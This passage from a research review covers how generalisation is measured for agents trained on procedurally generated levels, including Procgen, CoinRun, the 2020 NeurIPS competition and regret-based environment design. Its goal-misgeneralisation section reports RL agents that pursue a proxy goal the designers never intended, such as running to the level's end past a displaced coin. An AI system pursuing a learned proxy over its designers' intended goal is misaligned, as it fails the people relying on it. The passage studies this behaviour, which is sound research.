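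One problem is that these QD-scores use different cells, so they aren't on the same scale. *Quality Diversity* avoids this by scoring every algorithm on the same 1,024 combinations of directions, whatever description guided its search, and by measuring distance to the goal along routes the robot could drive. Even so, the score was a poor guide to which algorithms could solve a maze. In the easiest of three hand-designed mazes, every algorithm found the goal in every run. One run of MAP-Elites filled all 1,024 cells but scored only 421,000 out of a possible 1,024,000, because many of its robots never left the main dead end. In a harder maze, algorithms guided by direction had QD-scores similar to those guided by final position, but made much less progress through the maze.

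The QD-score is a sensible measure for an engineer who wants a varied set of walking styles for a robot, but Feiden and Garcke object to relying on it to test whether an algorithm can escape dead ends. Researchers still do this. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025), for example, compares algorithms in a maze by QD-score and coverage (the share of cells filled) rather than by how often they reach the goal.

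*Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both archive size and success rate. In one of its maze tasks, ordinary novelty search collected about 3,060 solutions on average, against 2,890 for the paper's new method, but it reached the goal in only seven of ten runs, while the new method reached it in all ten. Ten runs are too few to establish either difference, but a reader who saw only the archive sizes would have no reason to prefer the new method.

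### How the description of behaviour changes the search

Feiden and Garcke's results only partly support their conclusion that the choice of algorithm mattered more than the description of behaviour. With the same description, Voronoi-Elites beat MAP-Elites by 2.7 to 7.4 percentage points, but changing the description changed Voronoi-Elites' result by up to 4.7 points.

In other mazes, the results depended almost entirely on the description. In the two harder mazes of *Quality Diversity*, every algorithm guided by direction alone did significantly worse than ordinary objective search, while all those that used final positions did significantly better. Coiffard and colleagues tested MAP-Elites with three descriptions in one fixed maze. It solved the maze within 200,000 trials using final positions, needed about 900,000 using average readings from the robot's range sensors, and didn't solve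 it using contacts with the walls.

Measuring final position has an advantage in a maze, because an algorithm that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the goal. If it sought new combinations of directions instead, it could try them all without reaching the goal.

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, looked for a more general explanation. They argue that two candidates should count as behaving alike if their descendants have similar chances of reaching each level of fitness after some number of mutations. In an artificial test, novelty search had to move a point from one corner of a 100-by-100 grid to the opposite corner. Points that mirror each other across the line from start to goal have descendants with identical chances, and treating each such pair as a single behaviour cut the average search from 63,440 trials to 27,427.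 Pairing points across the other diagonal reduces the number of behaviours just as much, but it groups points near the start with points near the goal, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded.

Kistemaker and Whiteson then ran novelty search in three mazes, describing the robot either by its final position or by its position at eight moments along the way. Final position worked better in the medium maze from 2008, and there was no significant difference in the hard one. In a new "star" maze with many narrow corridors, final position was substantially worse. They could not fully explain this, but found that many robots got stuck in the corridors. Those robots took different routes and ended in nearly the same place, so final position did not distinguish them, even though some may have had better prospects than others.

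A generator could therefore favour methods that use final positions by producing few mazes like the star. In Feiden and Garcke's mazes, where agents slide along walls instead of getting stuck against them, Voronoi-Elites solved 94.2% with final positions and 90.0% with whole paths. The ranking might reverse for a robot that steers badly in tight corridors. Comparing the two descriptions on several sets of mazes, each with a different corridor width, would test this.

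Comparing agents by final position can also cause errors if the algorithm measures distance through walls. Two agents on opposite sides of a wall then count as neighbours, and Voronoi-Elites may delete the one on the open route because the other is closer to the goal. *Towards QD-suite* (2022) uses a purpose-built test problem to show that quality-diversity algorithms may need to measure distance along paths within the search space and correct for biased mutations. Without both, they can have difficulty covering the space, even with very large archives.

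### Repeating the experiment

Feiden and Garcke don't name the maze generator in their four-page paper. They say every maze has a route to the goal, but not how many walls a maze has or whether it can contain loops. Both details affect the success rates. An agent can solve a maze with few walls by heading more or less straight for the goal, so SAC's 16.3% may largely reflect how many such mazes the generator produced. If another laboratory wrote its own generator and SAC solved 40% of the mazes, nobody could tell whether the algorithm or the mazes caused the higher rate.

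The paper also doesn't explain how its authors chose an archive of 72 networks, or extinctions down to 20 every 20 generations. If they tested settings on the same 100 mazes, some of the lead over MAP-Elites may be environment overfitting. The paper doesn't break down the results by maze either, so the 95% margin of error on MAP-Elites' 86.8% could be under 3 percentage points if the six runs in each maze were independent, or almost 7 if all six always had the same outcome.

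*Few-shot Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2021) describes its mazes more fully. It names the generator, a depth-first search with backtracking, and keeps training and test mazes separate, with 1,200 for training and 200 for testing at 8 by 8 squares, and 2,400 and 400 at 10 by 10. The method evolves a starting population that helps later searches solve new mazes quickly. In the smaller mazes, the average length of a search fell from about 60 generations to fewer than 5. This understates the improvement, because the average leaves out unsolved mazes, and about a fifth of the initial searches used all 200 generations without success. Counting those as 200 would raise the initial average to about 88.

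Recent studies of these algorithms have often used fixed mazes instead. Liu and colleagues built six tasks from two standard mazes by changing the start, the goal or the layout. MAP-Elites with final positions never reached the goal on three of the tasks, and reached it in at most three of ten runs on each of the others. Yet Coiffard and colleagues had found that it could solve one of the same two mazes quickly with their own settings and the usual start and goal. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) reports that MAP-Elites and several related methods had QD-scores close to zero in a maze where a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to walk as well as find its way.

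## Procgen: training on some levels and testing on others

The evolutionary maze experiments restarted learning in every maze, so they tested whether the learning algorithm was general. From 2018, researchers at OpenAI built games to test whether a trained agent generalises. They trained an agent on some generated levels, froze it, and scored it on levels it had never seen.

### Atari games and memorized play

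Before Procgen, researchers usually tested game-playing agents on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of old Atari console games. They trained an agent on a game and reported its score in that same game. An Atari game starts in much the same way every time and responds similarly to the same moves, so the agent keeps meeting nearly identical situations. It can score well by roughly repeating a sequence of moves that worked before, and the score doesn't show whether it has done that or learned to play.

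*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) cites experiments with generated mazes in which agents often memorized levels despite added randomness, such as sometimes repeating the agent's last move or starting each attempt at a random moment. An earlier benchmark split the levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* into training and test sets, but it had so few training levels that agents struggled to generalize, which made progress hard to measure. A generator avoids this shortage by supplying as many levels as a researcher wants.

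### CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues wrote a simple platform game called CoinRun. The character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles between them. The attempt ends if the character touches an obstacle or if time runs out after 1,000 steps. The agent gets a reward only for collecting the coin. It sees a small colour image of the area around the character, with the character's speed shown in one corner.

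The generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3. The difficulty influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. A seed determines everything about a level, and there are about four billion seeds.

The researchers trained eight agents, each on a fixed set of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth on a new random level in every attempt. Each agent trained for 256 million steps with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Each score is an average over 10,000 attempts, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. They also compared two neural networks, a small one from earlier Atari work and a deeper one called IMPALA.

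The generalisation gap is the score on the training levels minus the score on held-out levels:

$$\text{gap} = S_{\text{train}} - S_{\text{held-out}}$$

The table gives the percentage of levels solved, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Training levels | Small network: training | Held-out | Gap | IMPALA: training | Held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
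| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| New level every time | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

With 500 training levels, the small network solved 98% of the levels it had trained on and about 71% of the others. Both sets of levels come from the same generator and are equally hard on average, so the 27-point difference comes from having trained on particular levels. Testing only on the training levels would have overstated how well the network plays new ones.

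The gap between training and held-out scores can shrink because play improves on held-out levels or because it gets worse on training levels. When the number of training levels increased from 100 to 16,000, the small network's gap shrank by 31 points. About 21 of those points came from better play on held-out levels and the other 10 from worse play on training levels, probably because the network was too small to handle so many. IMPALA's gap shrank by 32.5 points, and all but about one of them came from better held-out play. A paper needs to report both scores because the gap alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

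Once researchers could measure the gap between training and test performance, they could also study ways to reduce it. With 500 training levels, several standard methods from supervised learning helped, such as penalizing large network weights or covering random parts of the image with coloured rectangles. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of them. Reinforcement learning researchers had seldom used such methods, presumably because they have no visible benefit when the training and test levels are the same.

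How many levels an agent needs depends heavily on the game. In a second game made of random mazes, an agent with 16,000 training levels still had a gap of nearly 12 points between its training and test scores, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 levels. In a larger platform game with many coins, the training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600. The researchers attribute the rise to the easy levels in a varied set, which teach skills useful in the harder ones. In supervised learning, by contrast, more training examples usually make the training set harder to fit.

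### Sixteen games

OpenAI released a larger set of games, the Procgen Benchmark, in 2019. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) describes its 16 games, which include a version of CoinRun without the painted speed. In every game the generator determines the backgrounds and the look of the objects, and usually also the layout and where or when objects and enemies appear.

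The layouts come from several kinds of generator:

- Maze and Heist use Kruskal's algorithm. Chaser, a game like *Pac-Man*, starts with a maze of the same kind and removes walls until no dead ends are left.
- CaveFlyer and Jumper use cellular automata. These start with a random pattern of rock and open space and repeatedly update each square according to its neighbours, which produces cave-like shapes.
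- Climber and Ninja add one platform at a time, each within reach of the last.
- Dodgeball divides its space into rooms recursively, much as Lehman and Stanley's maze generator does.

The designers believe that more than 99% of the levels in each game are solvable, but the generators don't guarantee it.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels of a game for 200 million steps, then measuring the score on unseen levels. They chose 500 because agents start to generalize at around that number. An easier setting uses 200 levels and 25 million steps. To combine the games into one score, they rescale each game's score so that 0 is roughly what an agent can achieve without seeing the screen and 1 is roughly the best possible score.

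They also trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents strongly overfitted the small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, training scores began to rise once the set was large enough, as they had in the platform game with many coins.

Another experiment imitated Atari games by starting every attempt on the same first level and continuing through the same sequence of levels until the agent failed. In most games, agents became competent on the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers put the levels in a random order, the scores collapsed. The agents had learned "almost nothing" about the game's levels in general, although their training scores had risen steadily. This is strong evidence that a fixed sequence can reward memorization, but it doesn't measure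 how much memorization there was in any published Atari result.

### Small gaps and random play

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues warn that in some games the gap is small only because the agent plays badly on both sets of levels; an agent that never moves, for example, has a gap of zero.

In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) proposes scoring random play on the same levels, as a simple safeguard. Keshari trained PPO on 200 levels of eight Procgen games at the easy setting and tested on 100 others. The table shows results for three of the games after 8 million training steps, and for Heist again after 25 million.

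| Game | Random play: training levels | Random play: held-out levels | Agent: training levels | Agent: held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 2.94 | 3.28 | 5.74 | 5.72 | 0.02 |
| Miner | 1.24 | 1.17 | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.55 |
| Heist | 3.54 | 3.15 | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| Heist, longer training | 3.54 | 3.15 | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |

A coin in CoinRun is worth 10 points, so the agent in the table reached the coin in only about 57% of both training and test levels. Random play reached it in about a third. The zero point of the Procgen scale for CoinRun is 5, the score of an agent that was trained without seeing the screen and gets about half the coins. The agent in the table was only slightly better than that. Its gap of 0.02 was so small because it had learned little of any kind, including little that was specific to its training levels, and not because it generalised perfectly.

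Miner and Heist have almost the same gap between training and held-out scores. In Miner, the agent scored five times as much as random play on held-out levels, so most of its skill carried over. In Heist, where the player collects keys to open locks in a maze, longer training raised the agent's score on the training levels by 2.5 points, but its held-out score stayed at the level of random play.

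The Heist figures also show that two samples of levels can differ in difficulty. Random play scored 0.39 more on the training levels than on the held-out ones, although random play involves no memorization. The difference may be due to chance, but if the training levels really were that much easier, only about 1.15 of the 1.54 points would come from training on them.

Most of Keshari's agents trained for about a third of the recommended time, and in some games they scored low even for that stage of training, so these figures don't show how well the best methods do. The Heist result probably isn't due to short training, since it also held after 25 million steps. Keshari also reads the original paper's plot for Heist as ending near 2 on held-out levels, which is no better than random play.

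### The 2020 competition

The organizers of a competition at the 2020 NeurIPS machine learning conference used Procgen to compare whole learning algorithms. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, report that 545 people registered and the organizers evaluated 4,805 submissions.

Entrants submitted training code rather than trained agents. The organizers ran it on the 16 public games and on four that entrants never saw, called Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone. In the generalisation track, the code could train on 200 levels of each game for 8 million steps, with a limit of two hours on one graphics processor. The organizers then tested each agent on 1,000 random levels of the game it had trained on. They could therefore assess whether the algorithm worked on new games and whether the agents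 it trained could handle new levels.

The winning team, TRI, scored 0.61 on the rescaled average, against 0.20 for the organizers' version of PPO. MSRL came second with 0.53. It also used PPO, and improved it only by penalizing large weights and carefully tuning the settings and network size. Its gain over the baseline was about four-fifths of TRI's. When a new method beats an untuned PPO on Procgen, the difference may therefore come from tuning.

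A second track set no limit on the number of training levels. The baseline scored 0.37 there, 0.17 more than with 200 levels, and TRI scored 0.77, 0.16 more. With 200 levels, the baseline's score was thus 46% lower and TRI's was 21% lower, though this comparison is rough because teams could enter different code in each track. The ten finalists' ranks in the two tracks were only weakly correlated (0.30), and the entrant who came second with unlimited levels came eighth with 200.

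Wider networks helped several other teams, and so did training on altered images, though MSRL found no benefit from altered images. Networks with memory were too slow for the time limit. One team that tried extra rewards for exploring new situations found that they made little difference to its final scores. The two-hour training limit put methods that need more computation at a disadvantage, so these findings apply when computation is limited.

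The four hidden games made up half of the score in the second round, but only a fifth in the final evaluation, where all 20 games counted equally. An algorithm that did 0.1 worse in each hidden game because its designers had fitted it to the public ones would have lost only 0.02 from its final score. That score was also the best of three trials, not the average. This favours algorithms whose results vary more, because the best of three results is typically about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

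### Comparing published results

Most Procgen results appear in papers that compare a new algorithm with earlier ones over a few runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed six such algorithms, with ten runs of each in every game.

One problem was that papers often scaled each score by dividing it by PPO's score in the same game, then averaged the results. Suppose a new algorithm scores 5% less than PPO in fifteen games and four times as much in the sixteenth, where PPO hardly scores at all. The average is then 1.14, which looks like a 14% improvement. Agarwal and colleagues found that a small number of games dominated such averages. They recommend the fixed Procgen scale and an average that leaves out the top and bottom quarters of all runs.

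They also examined how often algorithms presented as improvements beat the ones they were meant to improve on. For each of the 16 games, they estimated the chance that a run of the newer algorithm outscores a run of the older one, then averaged these chances. If the algorithms were equally good, the average would be 50%. For several published improvements, it was only 50% to 70%. UCB-DrAC, an algorithm that learns how best to alter the training images, had only a 40% to 50% chance of beating PLR, which chooses which training levels to repeat, although researchers had reported that UCB-DrAC was better.

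An algorithm that is slightly better can still lose many individual runs, so a figure of 60% doesn't mean that the improvement has a 40% chance of being false. Like the sign test, this measure ignores the size of each win. A figure below 50% is more damaging because it contradicts the reported ranking for someone who will run the algorithm only once.

Some later papers adopted these methods. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) reports confidence intervals and all four of the recommended summary measures. Jiang and colleagues tuned their algorithm on one game, BigFish, before testing it on all sixteen, which reduces environment overfitting on the other fifteen. Their method clearly beat the other methods on the median and on the average that leaves out extreme runs, but it only about matched the best of them on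 the ordinary mean.

Keshari's 2026 criticism is about how agents choose actions during a test, which most papers don't state. A trained agent assigns a probability to each of its 15 possible actions. It can then either sample an action from those probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, the same agents scored 5.93 on held-out levels when they sampled and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, which is worse than random play. In FruitBot, always taking the most probable action was better.

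The failure in Miner probably happened because an agent without randomness can repeat a useless move forever. One team in the 2020 competition had noticed that its agents got stuck when they always took the most probable action and died early when they drew actions at random. As a compromise, its agents still drew actions at random, but the team made the probable ones even more probable.

Keshari also checked the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven tested on held-out levels, and all eleven drew actions at random for agents of this kind, but in nine the testing code inherited that rule without setting it explicitly. Six reported running averages collected during training, which mix several versions of the agent. Keshari doesn't say that any published number is wrong, because every project treated training and held-out levels alike. The audit is a reason to ask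 which policy a published gap describes and how that policy compares with random play.

### Seeds as the only control

Suppose an agent fails on 30% of held-out CoinRun levels. The failures might come from long levels, closely spaced obstacles or unfamiliar backgrounds, but the score doesn't show which. The tester can choose only the seeds and the easy or hard setting, and changing the seed changes all three features at once.

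In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) mainly criticise such benchmarks for offering seeds as the only control. ("Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no practice in the new environment.) They argue that the only meaningful choice in designing a test is then how many levels to train on. Measuring how well an agent handles one particular change would require labelling the generated levels or taking the generator apart.

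They contrast this with environments whose properties a researcher can set directly. Suppose an agent trains in simulations that vary either friction or gravity between 0.5 and 1 while keeping the other at 1. A test with both at 0.5 shows whether the agent can handle a combination of changes it has met only separately. A test with friction at 0.2 shows whether it can handle values outside the training range, which is usually harder. An agent might pass one test and fail the other, but a benchmark that mixes these cases would give only a single average.

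Procgen still has several advantages. Its 16 games range from mazes to shooting games, so a method that works in all of them is unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of one game. They all use the same image size and the same 15 actions, so one program can learn any of them. They run at thousands of steps per second on one processor core. At the easy setting, a training run takes about three hours on a graphics processor, so one run in each game takes about 48 hours in total.

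Having few settings also makes results easier to compare. Kirk and colleagues warn that when an environment allows many kinds of test, researchers may use slightly different ones that favour different methods. They also accept that random generation is often the only good way to get a large variety of layouts. They recommend letting the generator fill in the details while the researcher controls the properties under study. Obstacle Tower, a game with generated floor plans and adjustable visual features, already worked partly like this, and later maze generators such as AMaze offer finer control.

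### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent gets the same reward whether it heads for the coin or heads right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested which of these two behaviors agents learn.

They trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, ten times as many levels as Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues had found necessary to close the generalisation gap. The agents learned to reach the end of the level reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable place in each level and tested the agents without further training. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

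No number of held-out levels from the original generator could have exposed this, because the generator always puts the coin at the end of the level. An agent that heads right and one that heads for the coin therefore get identical scores. The 2018 IMPALA agents that solved 97.8% of held-out levels could have been doing either. Langosco and colleagues had to change the game's code to put the coin elsewhere.

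They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new environment but gets little reward, because it behaves as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. In an ordinary failure to generalize, the agent gets stuck or dies. Whether running right is a failure depends on the target distribution. It suits the task if the coin will always be at the end of the level. But if the designers wanted an agent that collects coins wherever they are, the training levels did not distinguish that goal from running right.

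The agents might have learned to head for the wall at the end rather than to head right. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 attempts in which an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

PPO also trains a second network to estimate how much reward is still to come. This network's estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The two networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin during the same training process.

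The agents didn't ignore the coin completely. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss a coin that it couldn't see but might run into by accident, and their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than that.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with a different baseline and reported exact rates. Their agent, also trained on 100,000 levels, got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that moved right and jumped at random. With so many levels, the difference is too large to be chance, but Armstrong and colleagues think it comes from the agent avoiding monsters and other hazards. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

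When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, their agents missed it much less often, and higher percentages helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of the level could also find them elsewhere.

The same remedy worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues changed the Maze game, in which a mouse looks for cheese, so that the cheese was always in the top right corner. The trained agents went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. When the cheese was placed randomly within a region around the corner during training, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The amount of variety an agent needs evidently depends on the game, and the designer has to realize that the reward's position matters before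 varying it.

Features other than position can also stand in for the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 attempts. The colour and shape had always appeared together in training, so the reward it had received was consistent with either choice.

In a game adapted from Heist, the agent earned a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. It trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

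## Agents trained on generated levels and tested on human-designed ones

The CoinRun agents that ran past the displaced coin failed because the generator had never varied one feature. Human-designed levels can differ from generated ones in many features at once. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained agents on generated levels of four games, then tested them on new generated levels and on human-designed levels of the same games.

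### Four games and their generators

The games come from the General Video Game AI framework, a collection of more than 160 simple arcade games whose levels are grids of text characters. Each of the four has five human-designed levels, numbered 0 to 4. Justesen and colleagues studied those levels and wrote a generator for each game:

- In Zelda, the player finds a key and leaves through a door, and can kill enemies along the way. The generator makes a maze with Prim's algorithm, removes some walls at random, and puts the key, door and enemies far from the player.
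- In Solarfox, the player never stops moving and has to collect gems without hitting a bullet or the edge of the level. The generator places gems in one part of the map and repeats the pattern elsewhere.
- In Frogs, the player crosses roads and rivers to reach a goal at the top. The generator puts the player in the lowest empty row and makes each row in between a road, water or forest.
- In Boulderdash, the player collects at least ten gems and then finds the exit, avoiding enemies and falling boulders. The generator makes a cave with cellular automata and adds everything else at random.

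A difficulty setting from 0 to 1 controls how complicated a level's layout is and how many objects the level contains. In Frogs and Boulderdash, it also controls the size of the playable area. The generators can make roughly 10⁸ different levels of each game at low difficulty and 10²⁴ at high difficulty.

The agents learned from the screen image with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Some trained on one human-designed level, some on four, and others on a new generated level of fixed difficulty in every attempt. In a method called Progressive PCG (for "procedural content generation"), the difficulty started at 0, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. The difficulty stops rising when wins and losses balance, so unless the agent reaches the maximum, it ends up practising on levels it wins about half the time.

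Justesen and colleagues usually trained four agents with each training method and gave each agent 30 attempts at every test. Zelda was the only game in which they trained agents on human-designed levels, because of the computing power required.

### Scores in Zelda

An agent trained only on level 0 scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level, but did worse than one that pressed buttons at random on three of the other four human-designed levels. The table compares the broader kinds of training after 60 million steps.

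| Training levels | New generated levels, difficulty 1 | Human levels 0–3 | Human level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human levels 0–3 | 2.4 | 7.4 (trained on these) | 1.9 |
| Generated, difficulty 1 | 3.6 | 2.0 | −0.6 |
| Generated, progressive difficulty | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| None (random play) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Highest possible score | 6.9 | 8.5 | 8.0 |

Level 4 is the only human-designed level that was new to all of these agents. The best results on it came from training on four human-designed levels rather than on a practically unlimited supply of generated ones. On new generated levels, training on generated levels worked better. One level and a few agents are weak evidence, but we would expect this pattern if the generator's mazes differ from human ones in ways that affect play.

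Training longer on generated levels didn't help much either. Between 60 and 100 million steps, agents trained at a fixed difficulty improved from 3.6 to 4.4 on hard generated levels, while their average over the five human-designed levels went from 1.5 to 1.4. Agents trained with progressive difficulty improved only slightly on both. Justesen and colleagues call this overfitting at a higher level. The agent no longer memorizes individual levels, but it still overfits to the kind of levels the generator produces.

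### Mapping the levels

To see whether the generators could produce levels similar to the human-designed ones, the researchers generated 1,000 levels of each game at difficulty 1. They represented each generated and human-designed level as a list of zeros and ones that recorded which kind of object was on which square. They then used principal component analysis to reduce each list to two numbers, preserving as much of the variation between levels as possible. They used these numbers as coordinates and ran a clustering program to group levels that lay close together.

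The next table sets the maps beside the scores, for whichever training on generated levels worked better in each game.

| Game | Position of the human levels on the map | Share of maximum score: hard generated levels | Share of maximum score: human levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | Inside two of the three clusters | 63% | 45–76% |
| Zelda | Inside the only cluster | 62% | 12–42% |
| Boulderdash | All far outside the only cluster | 28% | 10–20% |
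| Frogs | Four near one small cluster, one far from everything | 57% | 0% |

The Solarfox results fit the idea that agents do well on human-designed levels if the generator can make similar ones. The generator produces levels with green gems, blue gems or both, and each human-designed level has gems of only one colour. However, the figures come from a single trained agent. In Boulderdash, the human-designed levels have a fixed amount of open space, while the generated ones are more like caves, and the agent's share of the maximum score fell by about half on the human-designed levels.

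In Frogs, the agents trained with progressive difficulty won 57% of their attempts on hard generated levels, but none of their 120 attempts at each of the five human-designed levels. (Agents trained only on hard levels learned nothing.) Level 4 has a river on the row where the player starts, which the generator never produces, and that may explain the failure there. But levels 0 to 3 lie near a cluster of generated levels, and Justesen and colleagues don't know why the agents failed on those.

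The map is too crude to settle the question because two numbers can't capture everything that differs between levels with hundreds of squares. Comparing the lists square by square also makes a maze look very different when it is moved one column to the right, even though it plays the same. Removing one log from a river barely changes the list but can make the crossing much harder. Adding human features to the Frogs generator one at a time, and retraining the agents after each addition, would be a better way to find out which features they lacked.

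### Choosing levels by regret

In Progressive PCG, the program adjusts only one number. In a larger field called unsupervised environment design, a person specifies what can vary, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm decides which of the possible levels the agent should train on next. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*.

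Random settings seldom produce anything like a maze. The opposite approach, choosing the levels where the agent scores lowest, tends to produce levels with the goal walled in. Dennis and colleagues therefore choose levels by regret, the best possible score on a level minus the agent's own:

$$\text{regret}(\pi,\theta) = U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - U_\theta(\pi)$$

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is the level, $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for that level, and *U* is the average score. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1. A maze the agent always solves has a regret of 1 − 1 = 0, and a maze with the goal walled in has a regret of 0 − 0 = 0. A maze the agent solves three times in ten has a regret of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the algorithm gives it priority over the other two.

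Dennis and colleagues proved that if the rewards separate success clearly enough from failure, and some policy can solve every solvable level, then a policy that minimizes its largest regret will also solve them all. Training produces such a policy if it reaches an equilibrium in which neither the agent nor the level-chooser can gain by changing alone, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach one.

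Nobody knows the best possible score in a complicated environment, so the algorithms estimate regret in different ways.

PAIRED, the algorithm in the 2020 paper, trains a second agent on the same levels. A third network places the walls, and its reward is the second agent's best score minus the first agent's average score. An impossible maze gives it no reward because both agents fail. If faster solutions score higher, its reward is highest for the easiest mazes that only the second agent can solve, so the difficulty should rise gradually.

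Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) doesn't build levels. It draws them at random, scores them, and returns more often to those with high scores. The original version, in *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), scored a level by the error in the agent's predictions of its own future reward. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, replaced this with two estimates of regret. One averages how much better the agent did than it had predicted, ignoring the moments when it did worse. The other is

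$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\big)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the best score the agent has ever had on the level and $V(s_t)$ is the score it predicts at step *t*. If the agent has solved a maze once, for a score of 1, and now predicts 0.3 throughout, the estimate is 0.7. If it has never solved the maze, $R_{\max}$ is 0 and the estimate is low, although the true regret is as high as it can be.

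Jiang and colleagues also stopped training the agent on newly drawn levels and used them only to find good levels to replay. The theory suggested this change, and the resulting "robust" PLR did better even though the agent learned from less data.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang et al., 2022) introduced ACCEL, which also makes small random changes to levels with high estimated regret. In mazes, it starts with empty rooms and adds or removes blocks. This works if similar levels have similar regret, so that a small edit to a useful level often gives another useful one.

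### The same few test mazes

Dennis and colleagues tested their agents mainly on hand-designed mazes. PAIRED's agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and one called Maze in 18%, even though PAIRED had no access to those mazes and was given no definition of a maze. Agents trained on random levels never solved either maze.

Jiang and colleagues expanded the test set to six fixed layouts and two generators that make a new maze for each attempt. The table shows average scores, where 1 is the best.

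| Test maze | Random levels | PAIRED | Robust PLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Labyrinth2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Maze2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| SixteenRooms | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| SixteenRooms2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| LargeCorridor (generated) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| PerfectMaze (generated) | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Agents trained with PAIRED did slightly better than agents trained on random levels on the first four mazes, but much worse on the other four. A researcher who tested only on labyrinths would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who tested on rooms and corridors, which is an old problem with hand-designed mazes. Robust PLR's advantage over random levels is more reliable, because it did better on six of the eight mazes and worse on only one.

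The settings of the training generator mattered as much as the test mazes. According to Jiang and colleagues, PAIRED could place up to 50 blocks in the 2020 comparison, but the random mazes had only 25. When both could use 50, agents trained on random levels did better than those trained with PAIRED. After 500 million steps, they also did about as well as agents trained with the replay methods, succeeding on nearly every attempt at most of the test mazes. Jiang and colleagues made 25 blocks their main setting because 50 didn't separate the methods. That is reasonable for an informative comparison, but it means the advantage of choosing levels by regret appeared mainly when the generator placed too few blocks to make good mazes by chance.

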